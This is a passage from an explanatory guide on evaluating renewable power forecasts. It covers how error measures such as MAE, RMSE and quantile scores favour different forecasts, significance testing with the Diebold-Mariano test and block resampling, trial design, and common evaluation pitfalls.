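The Australian wind farm from the first section gives a cleaner test, because Messner and colleagues fitted the same kind of model three times and changed only the error it minimised. The model turns a day-ahead wind speed forecast into a power forecast. One version minimised the squared error, another the absolute error, and the third a *quantile score*, which is an absolute error that weights over-forecasts by 0.7 and under-forecasts by 0.3.

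By the same argument about tiny steps, raising a forecast now costs 0.7 times the probability below it and saves 0.3 times the probability above it. These balance when 30% of the probability lies below, so the best forecast is the 30% quantile, the value that output stays under 30% of the time. On the 6,789 test hours, the scores as percentages of capacity were:

| Fitted to | MSE | MAE | Quantile score |
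|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 14.27 | 7.27 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 13.54 | 6.61 |
| Quantile score | 4.63 | 15.29 | 5.67 |

No version is best on every measure. The quantile version has a 13% higher MAE than the absolute-error version and a 14% lower quantile score. A buyer who judged by MAE would reject the quantile version, even if over-forecasts cost that buyer more than twice as much as under-forecasts.

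The choice between MAE and RMSE matters less here. The squared-error and absolute-error versions both have an RMSE of 18.6% of capacity, but the absolute-error version has a 5% lower MAE, so it would be the safer choice for someone who didn't know which measure to use. On the first 200 test hours alone, though, the squared-error version had the lower MAE as well, so a short test can hide the effect.

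### 32,400 solar forecasts

Mayer and Yang studied the same conflict on a much larger scale. They used an earlier set of 32,400 *model chains*, sequences of physical formulas that turn a weather forecast into a forecast of a solar plant's output. Each chain had produced day-ahead forecasts for every quarter-hour of a year.

Many of the chains were worse than others on both measures, so the choice of measure didn't matter for rejecting them. No chain had both the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. The best chains formed a *Pareto front*, a set in which any chain with a lower MAE than another has a higher RMSE. Against the combined reference of persistence and climatology, the chain with the lowest RMSE had an RMSE skill of 36.13%, and the chain with the lowest MAE had 33.65%. The lowest skill of any chain was 27.26%, so the gap of about 2.5 points between these two is more than a quarter of the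 range across all chains.

Much of that gap comes from how strongly the forecasts vary. Mayer and Yang had shown that forecasts tuned for squared error vary less than the observations, while those tuned for absolute error vary about as much as the observations. The potential RMSE skill from the section on reference forecasts allows for this, because it is calculated after applying the best straight-line correction to each forecast.

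To find what that correction achieves, replace the forecast f by a + b·f. The constant a can remove the bias completely. What remains is the variance of the errors, which by the split used for Murphy's decomposition is

b²·s_f² + s_y² − 2b·ρ·s_f·s_y

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and observations. This is smallest at b = ρ·s_y/s_f, and putting that value back in leaves s_y²(1 − ρ²), the corrected MSE that the earlier formula for the potential skill starts from.

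On the potential score, the RMSE-tuned chain reaches 36.42% and the MAE-tuned chain 36.07%, so almost all of the gap disappears. The correction would lower the RMSE of the MAE-tuned chain by 3.6% (from 0.6635 to 0.6393 of the reference's) but that of the RMSE-tuned chain by only 0.5%, because it was already close to its potential. The two chains contain about the same information about tomorrow's sunshine and differ mainly in how they turn it into a forecast.

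Potential skill ignores bias, so it can stay high when errors are large. Site A's forecasts have an RMSE of 7.94 MW, against 10.7 MW for the combined reference, which gives an actual skill of 26%. Their potential skill is 47%. Adding 30 MW to every forecast would raise the RMSE to 33.4 MW and lower the actual skill to −211%, but the potential skill would still be 47%. Mayer and Yang found chains in their own set with high potential skill and large errors. They also advise caution when the target is a low or high quantile, since potential skill is based on squared error.

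It is therefore useful for comparing methods from papers that tuned for different measures. Someone buying a forecast should look at the actual skill, because a supplier who left a correctable bias in place will probably not correct it next month.

### Series that are mostly zero

If an outcome is more likely than not to be zero, its median is zero, so always forecasting zero has the lowest expected MAE. According to R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019), zero will always be among the most accurate forecasts by MAE for intermittent demand, where most days have no sales.

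Take the earlier product that sells one unit on 10 days of a month and none on the other 20, and suppose nobody can tell the days apart in advance:

| Daily forecast | MAE | RMSE | Forecast for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 30 |

A shop that picks its forecasting software by MAE would choose the one that forecasts no sales, and so would never restock. Only the forecast of one third gets the month's total right, and it has the lowest RMSE. The MASE and the nMAE (mean) rank the forecasts in the same order as the MAE, because each is the MAE divided by a constant.

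Neither 0 nor 1/3 may be the right number of units to keep on the shelf each day. If a missed sale costs the shop four times as much as an unsold unit, the best stock is the 80% quantile of demand, which is one unit. Any ratio above two gives the same answer, because the probability of selling nothing is two thirds.

### Why squared error blurs the weather

Forecasting the mean has an odd effect on weather maps. Suppose a storm will add 40 knots of wind at one of four places, all equally likely. A forecaster could put the full storm at one of the places, spread it as 10 knots at each, or leave it out. The expected scores, averaged over the four places, are:

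| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm at one place | 15 | 24.5 |
| 10 knots everywhere | 15 | 17.3 |
| No storm | 10 | 20.0 |

The only forecast with a storm has the worst RMSE and ties for the worst MAE. A storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the forecast put it and one where it hit. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. Switching to MAE would not solve the problem, because the faint smear has the best RMSE and the forecast with no storm has the best MAE.

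AI weather models typically learn by minimising squared error, so they learn to smear. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain this by splitting the squared error by the size of weather patterns, from thousands of kilometres down to tens. For each size, write a_f and a_y for the strength of the forecast and observed patterns and ρ for how well they line up. Then

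squared error = (a_f − a_y)² + 2·a_f·a_y·(1 − ρ)

The second term shrinks when a_f shrinks, so a model can lower its error by weakening any pattern it can't place well. If a_y = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a full-strength forecast has an error of 1 and a half-strength forecast has an error of 0.75. The best strength equals the correlation, as in Murphy's scale penalty. Small patterns are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so the model weakens them first.

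Subich and colleagues changed only the second term, replacing a_f·a_y with the larger of a_f² and a_y², so that weakening a pattern no longer makes the term smaller. In the example, the half-strength forecast now has an error of 1.25 and the full-strength forecast still has 1, so the realistic one wins. They then used the new measure to briefly retrain GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model originally trained on squared error. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch.

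The original GraphCast had lost a quarter of the variability at a scale of 1,250 km in its five-day forecasts. The retrained model had no comparable loss. Its limit of about 160 km is the scale at which it begins to produce too much variability, so calling it "eight times sharper" would be imprecise. The effect on hurricanes is easier to interpret. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, but only the retrained one gave it a realistic strength. Over the summer of 2022, the two versions had equivalent position errors, but the original's storms were too weak and became weaker with lead time.

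Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI weather models on 30 starting dates. They report that all seven models trained on squared error lost fine detail as the lead time grew. At five days, their forecasts had less than half the observed energy in patterns about 500 km across, and by day 15 the same was true of patterns about 1,300 km across. The three models trained on other measures kept their fine detail. AIFS, the ECMWF model with the weak cyclones described earlier, is one of the seven. Its ensemble version, trained on a relative of the MAE for probabilistic forecasts, is one of the three.

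The ten models also differ in design and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training measure. The pattern also has exceptions, since Pangu-Weather, which was trained on squared error, had too much energy at some small scales, as did Atlas, which wasn't trained on squared error. Subich and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the training measure of an existing model. Together, the two studies are good evidence that squared error causes most of the blurring.

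A blurred forecast loses little for someone who needs the average wind over a large region, but anyone who needs to know how strong the worst wind will be should not choose between models by RMSE.

### Accurate forecasts and useful ones

Messner and colleagues give an example in which the more accurate forecast is nearly useless. Technicians can service a turbine only when it stands still, so they need forecasts of hours with zero output. The test had 594 such hours. Messner and colleagues compared the version fitted to absolute error with a crude rule that forecasts a suitable hour whenever the weather forecast has wind below 3 metres per second.

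| | Absolute-error model | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable hours forecast | 4 | 511 |
| Of these, actually suitable | 1 | 206 |
| Suitable hours missed | 593 | 388 |
| Share of all hours right | 91.2% | 89.8% |

The model is right more often, but it finds only one suitable hour in nine months. It forecasts the median, which is zero only when a standstill is more likely than not, and a day-ahead forecast can rarely establish that. A forecast that never predicted a suitable hour would be right 91.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model.

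The crude rule sends technicians out for nothing 305 times, against three times for the model. The rule is better only if a successful visit is worth more than about 1.5 times the cost of a wasted one.

The same happens at the charging site in Southampton, with costs in place of hours. Dehghan and colleagues charged each model three times as much for each unit of energy promised but not delivered as for each unit delivered beyond the promise. By the argument above for the 30% quantile, the best promise is the 25% quantile. One of the five models had a 2% to 7% higher RMSE than the combination, depending on the test, but its costs were 12% to 13% lower. The penalty is a simplification that ignores the site's battery, and the models used weather data recorded afterwards, so the savings are only illustrative.

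Developers can also train a model directly on cost. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) compares a forecasting model trained for accuracy with one trained to minimise the cost of running power plants on a simulated grid. The cost-trained model reduced that cost by 2.8%, although its energy score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts for several places at once, was 18.5% worse. On a larger, more congested grid, the saving was 3.3%, rising to 5.2% when the amount of wind and solar power doubled. Steadily improving forecast accuracy did not systematically lower the cost.

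### Penalty rules that reward different forecasts

Grid operators often decide which forecast is best without meaning to. According to Mayer and Yang, China's regional grids use four different penalty schemes for solar forecast errors, each of which implies a different target.

For example, a hypothetical plant has a 40% chance of delivering 20 MW at noon tomorrow, a 30% chance of 60 MW and a 30% chance of 70 MW. One grid charges a fixed fee for any forecast error above 5 MW, and another charges for each megawatt of error above 5 MW.

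| Forecast (MW) | RMSE | MAE | Chance of the fixed fee | Average MW charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | **22.4** | 21.6 | 100% | 16.6 |
| 55 | 23.8 | 20.0 | 70% | **15.0** |
| 60 | 25.9 | **19.0** | 70% | 15.5 |
| 65 | 28.7 | 21.0 | **40%** | 16.0 |

Each forecast is best in one column. The mean, 47 MW, has the lowest RMSE but always incurs the fixed fee, because the plant never delivers close to 47 MW. The forecast of 65 MW has the highest RMSE but incurs the fixed fee least often, because it is within 5 MW of two of the three outcomes.

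Yang and Kleissl (2023), in *Summarizing ensemble NWP forecasts for grid operators*, tested this with ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of sunshine. For each measure of error, they reduced the ensemble to the single number that theory recommends. These forecasts were always more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast, whichever measure they used, but in many cases they were worth less money under the grid operators' penalty rules. Value didn't rise steadily with accuracy, and the relation depended on when a penalty started and how it grew.

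### One measure or several?

Researchers disagree about whether to score a forecast with several measures. In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, Kolassa (2020) argues that doing so makes no sense. A forecast can be tuned for only one measure, so a poor score on the others shows only that it wasn't tuned for them. Mayer and Yang accept several measures as a way of understanding a forecast, but want the final judgement to use the one the forecaster was aiming at.

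Messner and colleagues recommend judging forecasts by the cost of their errors when that cost is known. They know of almost no case in wind power where costs grow with the square of the error. They consider it far more common for costs to be proportional to the error, often with different rates for forecasts that are too high and too low. If the costs are unclear, change over time or differ between users, they recommend choosing a forecast based on a combination of bias, MAE, RMSE and several quantile scores.

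Kolassa's argument is strongest for a contest, where it is unfair to rank people on a target they weren't given. It is weaker for a buyer who must choose between existing forecasts and can't ask for new ones, because the buyer will pay for the errors whatever the forecaster was aiming at. A good compromise is to choose one measure from the costs before the test, tell every supplier what it is, and use the others only for diagnosis. If several departments need the forecast for different decisions, each can ask for its own version. Mayer took this approach in an earlier comparison of solar forecasting methods, tuning every method once for MAE and once for MSE, and found that even the choice of method depended on the measure.

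Announcing the measure doesn't make a comparison fair if only some of the models are trained on it. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that judge by MAE, train the new method on absolute error and train all its competitors on squared error. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its design. Readers can check which error each model minimised in training. If the errors differ, a narrow win by MAE is weaker evidence that the new method is better.

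A forecaster can avoid choosing between MAE and RMSE in advance by publishing probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Each user can then take the mean, the median or whichever quantile matches their own costs, and evaluators can compare the forecasts by the CRPS without choosing one of these statistics. Probabilistic forecasts take more computing, and many grid operators still accept only a single number. Mayer and Yang warn that a better CRPS doesn't always lead to a lower MAE or RMSE once the probabilities are reduced to one number, so a buyer who will use only that number should test it directly.

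## How can one tell that a measured improvement is real?

A skill score is an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of hours and would differ over other hours. Over the full test at the Australian wind farm, the model fitted to absolute error had a 5% lower MAE than the one fitted to squared error. Over the first 200 hours, however, the model fitted to squared error had a 7% lower MAE, at 12.93% of capacity against 13.97%. Messner and colleagues conclude that 200 hours are too few to choose between the models.

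Chance alone can produce a 1% difference between two versions of one weather model that are identical apart from small perturbations. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015), an ECMWF technical memorandum, found that with 60 forecasts a change in the five-day forecast score has to exceed 1% to be statistically significant. Many useful improvements are smaller than 0.5%, so ECMWF had made 360 forecasts its routine minimum, according to the memorandum. If the forecasts were independent, chance differences would shrink with the square root of their number, from 1% at 60 forecasts to about 0.4% at 360.

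### Errors in a row repeat each other

Two hundred hours of data cover only about eight days. If a storm arrives six hours late, the forecast is wrong for several hours in a row for the same reason, and the later errors add little information. *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 3* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) recommends 90 to 120 days of continuous data, because weather typically stays correlated for three to four days and, as a rule of thumb, a statistical sample needs about 30 independent cases. By the same reasoning, 200 hours contain only two or three independent cases.

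If the correlation between one hour and the next is φ, and it fades by the same factor with every further hour, then N hours tell us about as much about the average as

N × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent hours. With φ = 0.9, 200 hours are worth about 11 independent ones, and the 8,760 hours of a year are worth about 460. The uncertainty of the average is then more than four times as large as a formula for independent data would give.

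To compare two forecasts, one needs the correlation over time of the *difference* between their scores, which is often weaker than that of the scores themselves. Two forecasts that rely on the same weather model tend to miss the same storm, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared error. Messner and colleagues show the benefit by splitting part of the test record into ten pieces of 400 hours. The MSE varied so much between pieces that the ranges of the three models overlapped, but in every piece the model fitted to the quantile score had a higher MSE than the one fitted to squared error, typically by about 30%.

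### The Diebold-Mariano test, step by step

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for differences in forecast accuracy in 1995. It gives the probability that two equally good forecasts would differ by chance by at least the measured amount.

Suppose an old and a new model forecast the output of the same wind farm for twelve days, made up of three four-day spells of weather. The new model's MAE each day is 3 MW lower than the old model's in the first spell, 1 MW higher in the second and 1 MW lower in the third.

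1. Subtract the old model's score from the new model's for each day. This gives the differences dₜ, which are −3 four times, +1 four times and −1 four times.
2. Average them. The mean difference d̄ is −1 MW, so the new model looks better.
3. Calculate how much the differences vary, and how strongly each one resembles the difference k days earlier:

γₖ = (1/N) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ₖ − d̄)

4. Divide the mean difference by its standard error:

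DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / N)

5. Compare the result with the standard normal distribution, in which values beyond ±1.96 occur 5% of the time.

In the example γ₀, the ordinary variance, is 2.67, while γ₁ is 1.67 and γ₂ is 0.67. With these two lags the sum is 7.33, the standard error is √(7.33/12) = 0.78 MW and DM is −1.28. The corresponding probability, the p-value, is 0.20, so a difference this large would be unremarkable between two equally good models. Without γ₁ and γ₂ the standard error would be 0.47 MW, DM would be −2.12 and p would be 0.03, which most papers would report as a significant improvement. (Twelve days are far too few for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. The example is short so that readers can check it.)

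The evaluator has to choose how many lags to include. Too few miss some of the correlation, but too many are also a problem because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. If the sum includes every possible lag, it is always exactly zero and the test breaks down. The number of lags should therefore cover the days over which weather stays correlated but remain far smaller than the length of the record. Diebold and Mariano also suggest a separate test for each lead time, since forecasts for overlapping periods share errors.

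A p-value of 0.20 doesn't mean that there is a 20% probability that the models are equally good. A high p-value doesn't prove that they are equally good either, because the test period may have been too short to show a difference. For the Australian farm, the test on squared errors gives p = 0.98 when it compares the model fitted to absolute error with the one fitted to squared error, whose MSEs are the same to two decimals. When it compares the quantile model with the squared-error model, p is about one in a hundred million.

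### Resampling in blocks

Bootstrap resampling estimates the uncertainty of any score, including a skill score. The evaluator draws days at random from the test record, putting each one back, until the new record is as long as the original. The evaluator then recalculates the skill from the new record, repeats this hundreds of times and uses the spread of the results as the estimate. Both forecasts must use the same drawn days.

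Drawing single days breaks up the runs of similar errors, which makes the spread too narrow. Drawing blocks of consecutive days corrects this. In the twelve-day example, the new model is no better than the old one in only 2.5% of the records made by drawing single days. With four-day blocks, which keep each spell of weather together, this rises to 15% (4 of the 27 possible draws).

An evaluation needs many blocks, each longer than the correlation lasts. Three are far too few for a real evaluation, while a year of wind power data gives 52 weekly blocks.

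### One year of data, then a live trial

Messner and colleagues used both methods, with single-hour resampling, to test whether adding forecast wind direction to forecast wind speed improves a wind power model. They split a year of data into six parts, each containing two months half a year apart, such as January and July. They trained both models on five parts, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. Adding direction reduced the MAE from 0.136 to 0.133 of capacity, a skill of about 2% against the speed-only model, and the error was lower in all six parts. The Diebold-Mariano test gave p = 0.002.

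The resampling gave a similar skill but understated the uncertainty. The middle half of the resampled skill scores spanned only 0.4 percentage points, which puts the skill roughly seven standard errors above zero, compared with about three for the Diebold-Mariano result. Messner and colleagues warn that resampling data points one at a time can have this effect.

They then simulated a live trial on later data, in which the evidence built up week by week:

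| Weeks of data | MAE skill against the old model | p | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2% | 0.850 | No |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.149 | No |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.183 | No |
| 15 | 3.1% | 0.005 | Yes |
| 30 | 1.9% | 0.027 | Yes |
| 45 | 2.4% | 0.002 | Yes |

The new model had a lower MAE in 17 of the first 30 weeks, a higher one in eight and the same in five. Resampling suggested that the trial was inconclusive until at least week 10, when the Diebold-Mariano test was also still inconclusive. Messner and colleagues conclude that three to four months were enough.

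That was partly good luck. The DM value grows with the square root of the trial's length, and it was about 3.1 after a year. If the measured 2% is the true improvement, an average trial would reach 1.96 after about 21 weeks, so half of all trials of that length would still fail to show the improvement. For an 80% chance of showing it, a trial needs to last about ten months. If the true improvement is 1%, the same chance requires more than three years.

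The p-value also rose between weeks 15 and 30. A buyer who checks every few weeks and stops at the first p below 0.05 is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. With ten evenly spaced checks, two equally good forecasts produce a "significant" difference about 19% of the time. Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 2*, advise fixing the start and end dates beforehand and using the same dates for every supplier.

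They also doubt that small buyers should run trials at all. For a portfolio under 500 MW, a trial usually takes a lot of staff time for about six months, and statistically significant results are hard to get. For a portfolio under 100 MW, a trial with many suppliers can easily cost more than a year's forecasts. They advise choosing a supplier by its methods and experience, paying it partly by results and making it easy to switch.

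A statistically significant improvement may still be too small to matter. At a 100 MW farm, cutting MAE from 0.136 to 0.133 of capacity reduces the average error by 0.3 MW, or about 2,600 MWh over a year. Whether that pays for a new forecasting system depends on how much forecast errors cost.

### Faults that a significance test misses

The Diebold-Mariano test takes the scores as given, so it can confirm an improvement that comes entirely from the design of the comparison.

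Comparing errors from different test periods can be misleading. In Messner's trial the old model's MAE was 0.077 of capacity in week 18 and 0.195 in week 19, so two papers that tested it in different weeks could report errors that differ by a factor of 2.5. A difference in season, site or lead time can be just as misleading.

Missing forecasts are harder to spot. Möhrlen and colleagues point out that a supplier can easily estimate which days will be difficult and deliver nothing for them. If the old model had skipped its three worst weeks out of 30, its average MAE would have fallen by 5%, more than twice the gain from adding wind direction. The usual remedy is to drop the missing hours for all suppliers. This makes the comparison fair but removes the hours that users may care about most, so the rules should also penalise missing forecasts. The evaluator should log delivery times, because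 otherwise a supplier can overwrite a forecast after newer data arrive or after the outcome is known. Möhrlen and colleagues say that such cheating is "not that uncommon" where the rules allow it.

Curtailment distorts the reference as well as the forecast. Suppose the wind would allow 80 MW but the grid operator holds a farm at 30 MW for six hours. Persistence forecasts 30 MW and is almost perfect, while a good weather-based forecast of 80 MW is 50 MW too high. A model that follows recent measurements would therefore look better than one that follows the weather. Removing the six hours from the test solves only part of the problem, because persistence still forecasts 30 MW for the first hour after the curtailment and misses by 50 MW, which makes the other forecasts look too good. To measure how well a forecast predicts the available power, evaluators also have to recalculate persistence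 without the curtailed values.

A model must be tested on data it was not trained on. Messner and colleagues warn against choosing test hours at random, because neighbouring hours, which have similar output, remain in the training data. They mostly avoid this by testing on whole months. A stricter method is to train on the first 12 months and forecast the 13th, then train on 13 months and forecast the 14th, as a forecaster would in practice. Results can also be misleading if a trial supplies more training data than would be available in real use. Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner warn that machine-learning methods may win a trial that offers several years of history and then do worse at sites with only a few months.

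Fitting the reference on the test data usually makes skill look too low, but it can create a false improvement when only one of two models is scored against that reference. In the earlier example, the combination of persistence and climatology has an MSE of 0.75V when fitted on the test period and 0.774V when fitted on earlier data. A forecast with an MSE of 0.60V has 20% skill against the first and 22.5% against the second. A developer who switches from the first reference to the second between versions could report a gain of 2.5 percentage points without changing the model.

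Trying many models on one test set has a larger effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants that are all exactly as good as the old model. If their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the usual 5% level. After ten weeks of a trial like Messner's, the best of the 20 would appear about 2% better on average, which is as much as the real gain from wind direction. Variants of one model usually have similar errors, so the effect is often smaller, but readers can't judge it unless the paper gives the number of variants. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on a separate period and use the test period once. Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of variants. For 20 variants this gives 0.0025, and Messner's p = 0.002 would only just pass.

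A large pre-trained model may have trained on the very values it has to forecast, because developers train these models on huge collections of public series, and public benchmarks use many of the same series. The overlap can also be indirect. A model trained on one wind farm's output for 2025 has information about the storms that hit the farm next door that year. A significance test won't detect the overlap, because the model's error is consistently lower on familiar data.

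Aksu and colleagues released GIFT-Eval with a training collection that leaves out the benchmark's test data, but this helps only if developers use it. A safer test uses data from after the model's training ended. *EnergyBench* (2026) does this by running live, so every forecast is finished before the outcome occurs. Earlier exposure to the test data therefore can't have inflated the scores of the pre-trained models there, which trailed the grid operators on wind and solar power.

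### Comparing skill between papers

Skill scores should help readers compare papers that tested different models on different data, because they allow for the difficulty of each test. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) checked how well this works in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*. They screened 2,335 search results, read 320 papers in full and collected 4,687 RMSE skill scores from 188 papers published between 2006 and 2022. Of the other 132 papers, 96 used a different error measure or reference and 22 left out basic information such as the lead time or the test set.

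A flexible regression that allows for nonlinear effects and interactions first showed that lead time matters most and splits the data into three groups. A linear regression for each group then related skill to the reference forecast, type of model, input data, climate, time step, lengths of the training and test periods, and year of publication, among other factors.

The reference made a huge difference. Other things being equal, skill was higher against the two simpler references than against the combination of smart persistence and climatology by these numbers of percentage points:

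| Lead time | Plain persistence | Smart persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 16 | 11 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 52 | 27 |
| Over 6 hours | 11 | 9 |

Skill rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points a year. For forecasts one to six hours ahead, switching the reference from the combination to plain persistence therefore raises the skill score by about as much as 35 years of progress.

Models that combined several forecasts and several methods did best. They beat simple time-series methods by 13 points up to one hour ahead, 21 points at one to six hours and 7 points beyond that. These figures follow the paper's regression table; its text swaps the first two. The 21-point figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Individual machine-learning models were no better than time-series methods at any lead time. Up to six hours ahead, skill was about 3 to 4 points lower for each extra year of testing, which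 suggests that short tests overstate the skill of new models.

Other findings deserve more caution. Nguyen and Müsgens report that skill rose by 3 points between 2006 and 2019, then by 10 points between 2021 and 2022. Most of the 10-point rise in their flexible regression comes from papers that used plain persistence as the reference, so it may reflect a few unusual papers more than a breakthrough. They also attribute lower skill after about 2,000 days of training data to over-fitting, but papers with such long records may differ in many other ways.

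The regressions explain only 21% of the variation in skill for forecasts up to one hour ahead, 51% at one to six hours and 46% beyond that. Nguyen and Müsgens had too little data to include plant size, the quality of sky cameras or whether the panels follow the sun. Climate still affected skill after they allowed for the reference, so a skill score doesn't fully remove the effect of a site's difficulty. The 4,687 scores average about 25 per paper, and scores from the same paper share data and methods. Like errors in consecutive hours, they carry less information than the same number of independent values, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. The analysis can also only include published results, and researchers rarely publish a new model that lost.

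A difference of a few points between the skill scores of two papers is weak evidence about which model is better. Running both models on the same data is much more reliable.

### What a report should contain

The wind power protocol by Madsen and colleagues sets a minimum of three normalised measures, the bias, MAE and RMSE, and adds the improvement over a reference forecast when forecasts are compared. Möhrlen and colleagues use the same three measures in their 2019 guide, over at least three months and ideally a year. They also recommend a histogram of the errors, which shows how often large errors occur. In an example they take from Madsen and colleagues, 68% of forecasts made one hour ahead had errors below 7.5% of capacity, but only 24% of those made 24 hours ahead did.

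A reader who wants to check or reuse a result needs somewhat more:

| Part of the report | What to give |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Sites, lead times, time step and time of issue |
| Data | Start and end dates of the training and test periods |
| Exclusions | Rules for missing, faulty, curtailed and night hours, and the share of hours dropped |
| Errors | Bias, MAE and RMSE, with the divisor and the capacity factor |
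| Reference | Its formula, the data behind it and its own error |
| Skill | The error measure, and a separate score for each lead time |
| Uncertainty | A p-value or interval that allows for correlation over time |
| Model selection | The number of models tried and the data used to choose between them |
| Pre-trained models | The end date of the training data and any overlap with the test |

The last two rows go beyond the minimum in the 2019 guide, but without them a reader can't rule out two of the faults described above.

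The current 2022 edition of the guide adds advice on probabilistic forecasts, data formats and examples of evaluations. IEA Wind also links to free software for the calculations, including evalprob4cast, an R package for probabilistic forecasts, and WE-Validate, a Python tool that compares wind forecasts with measurements using error measures the user chooses.
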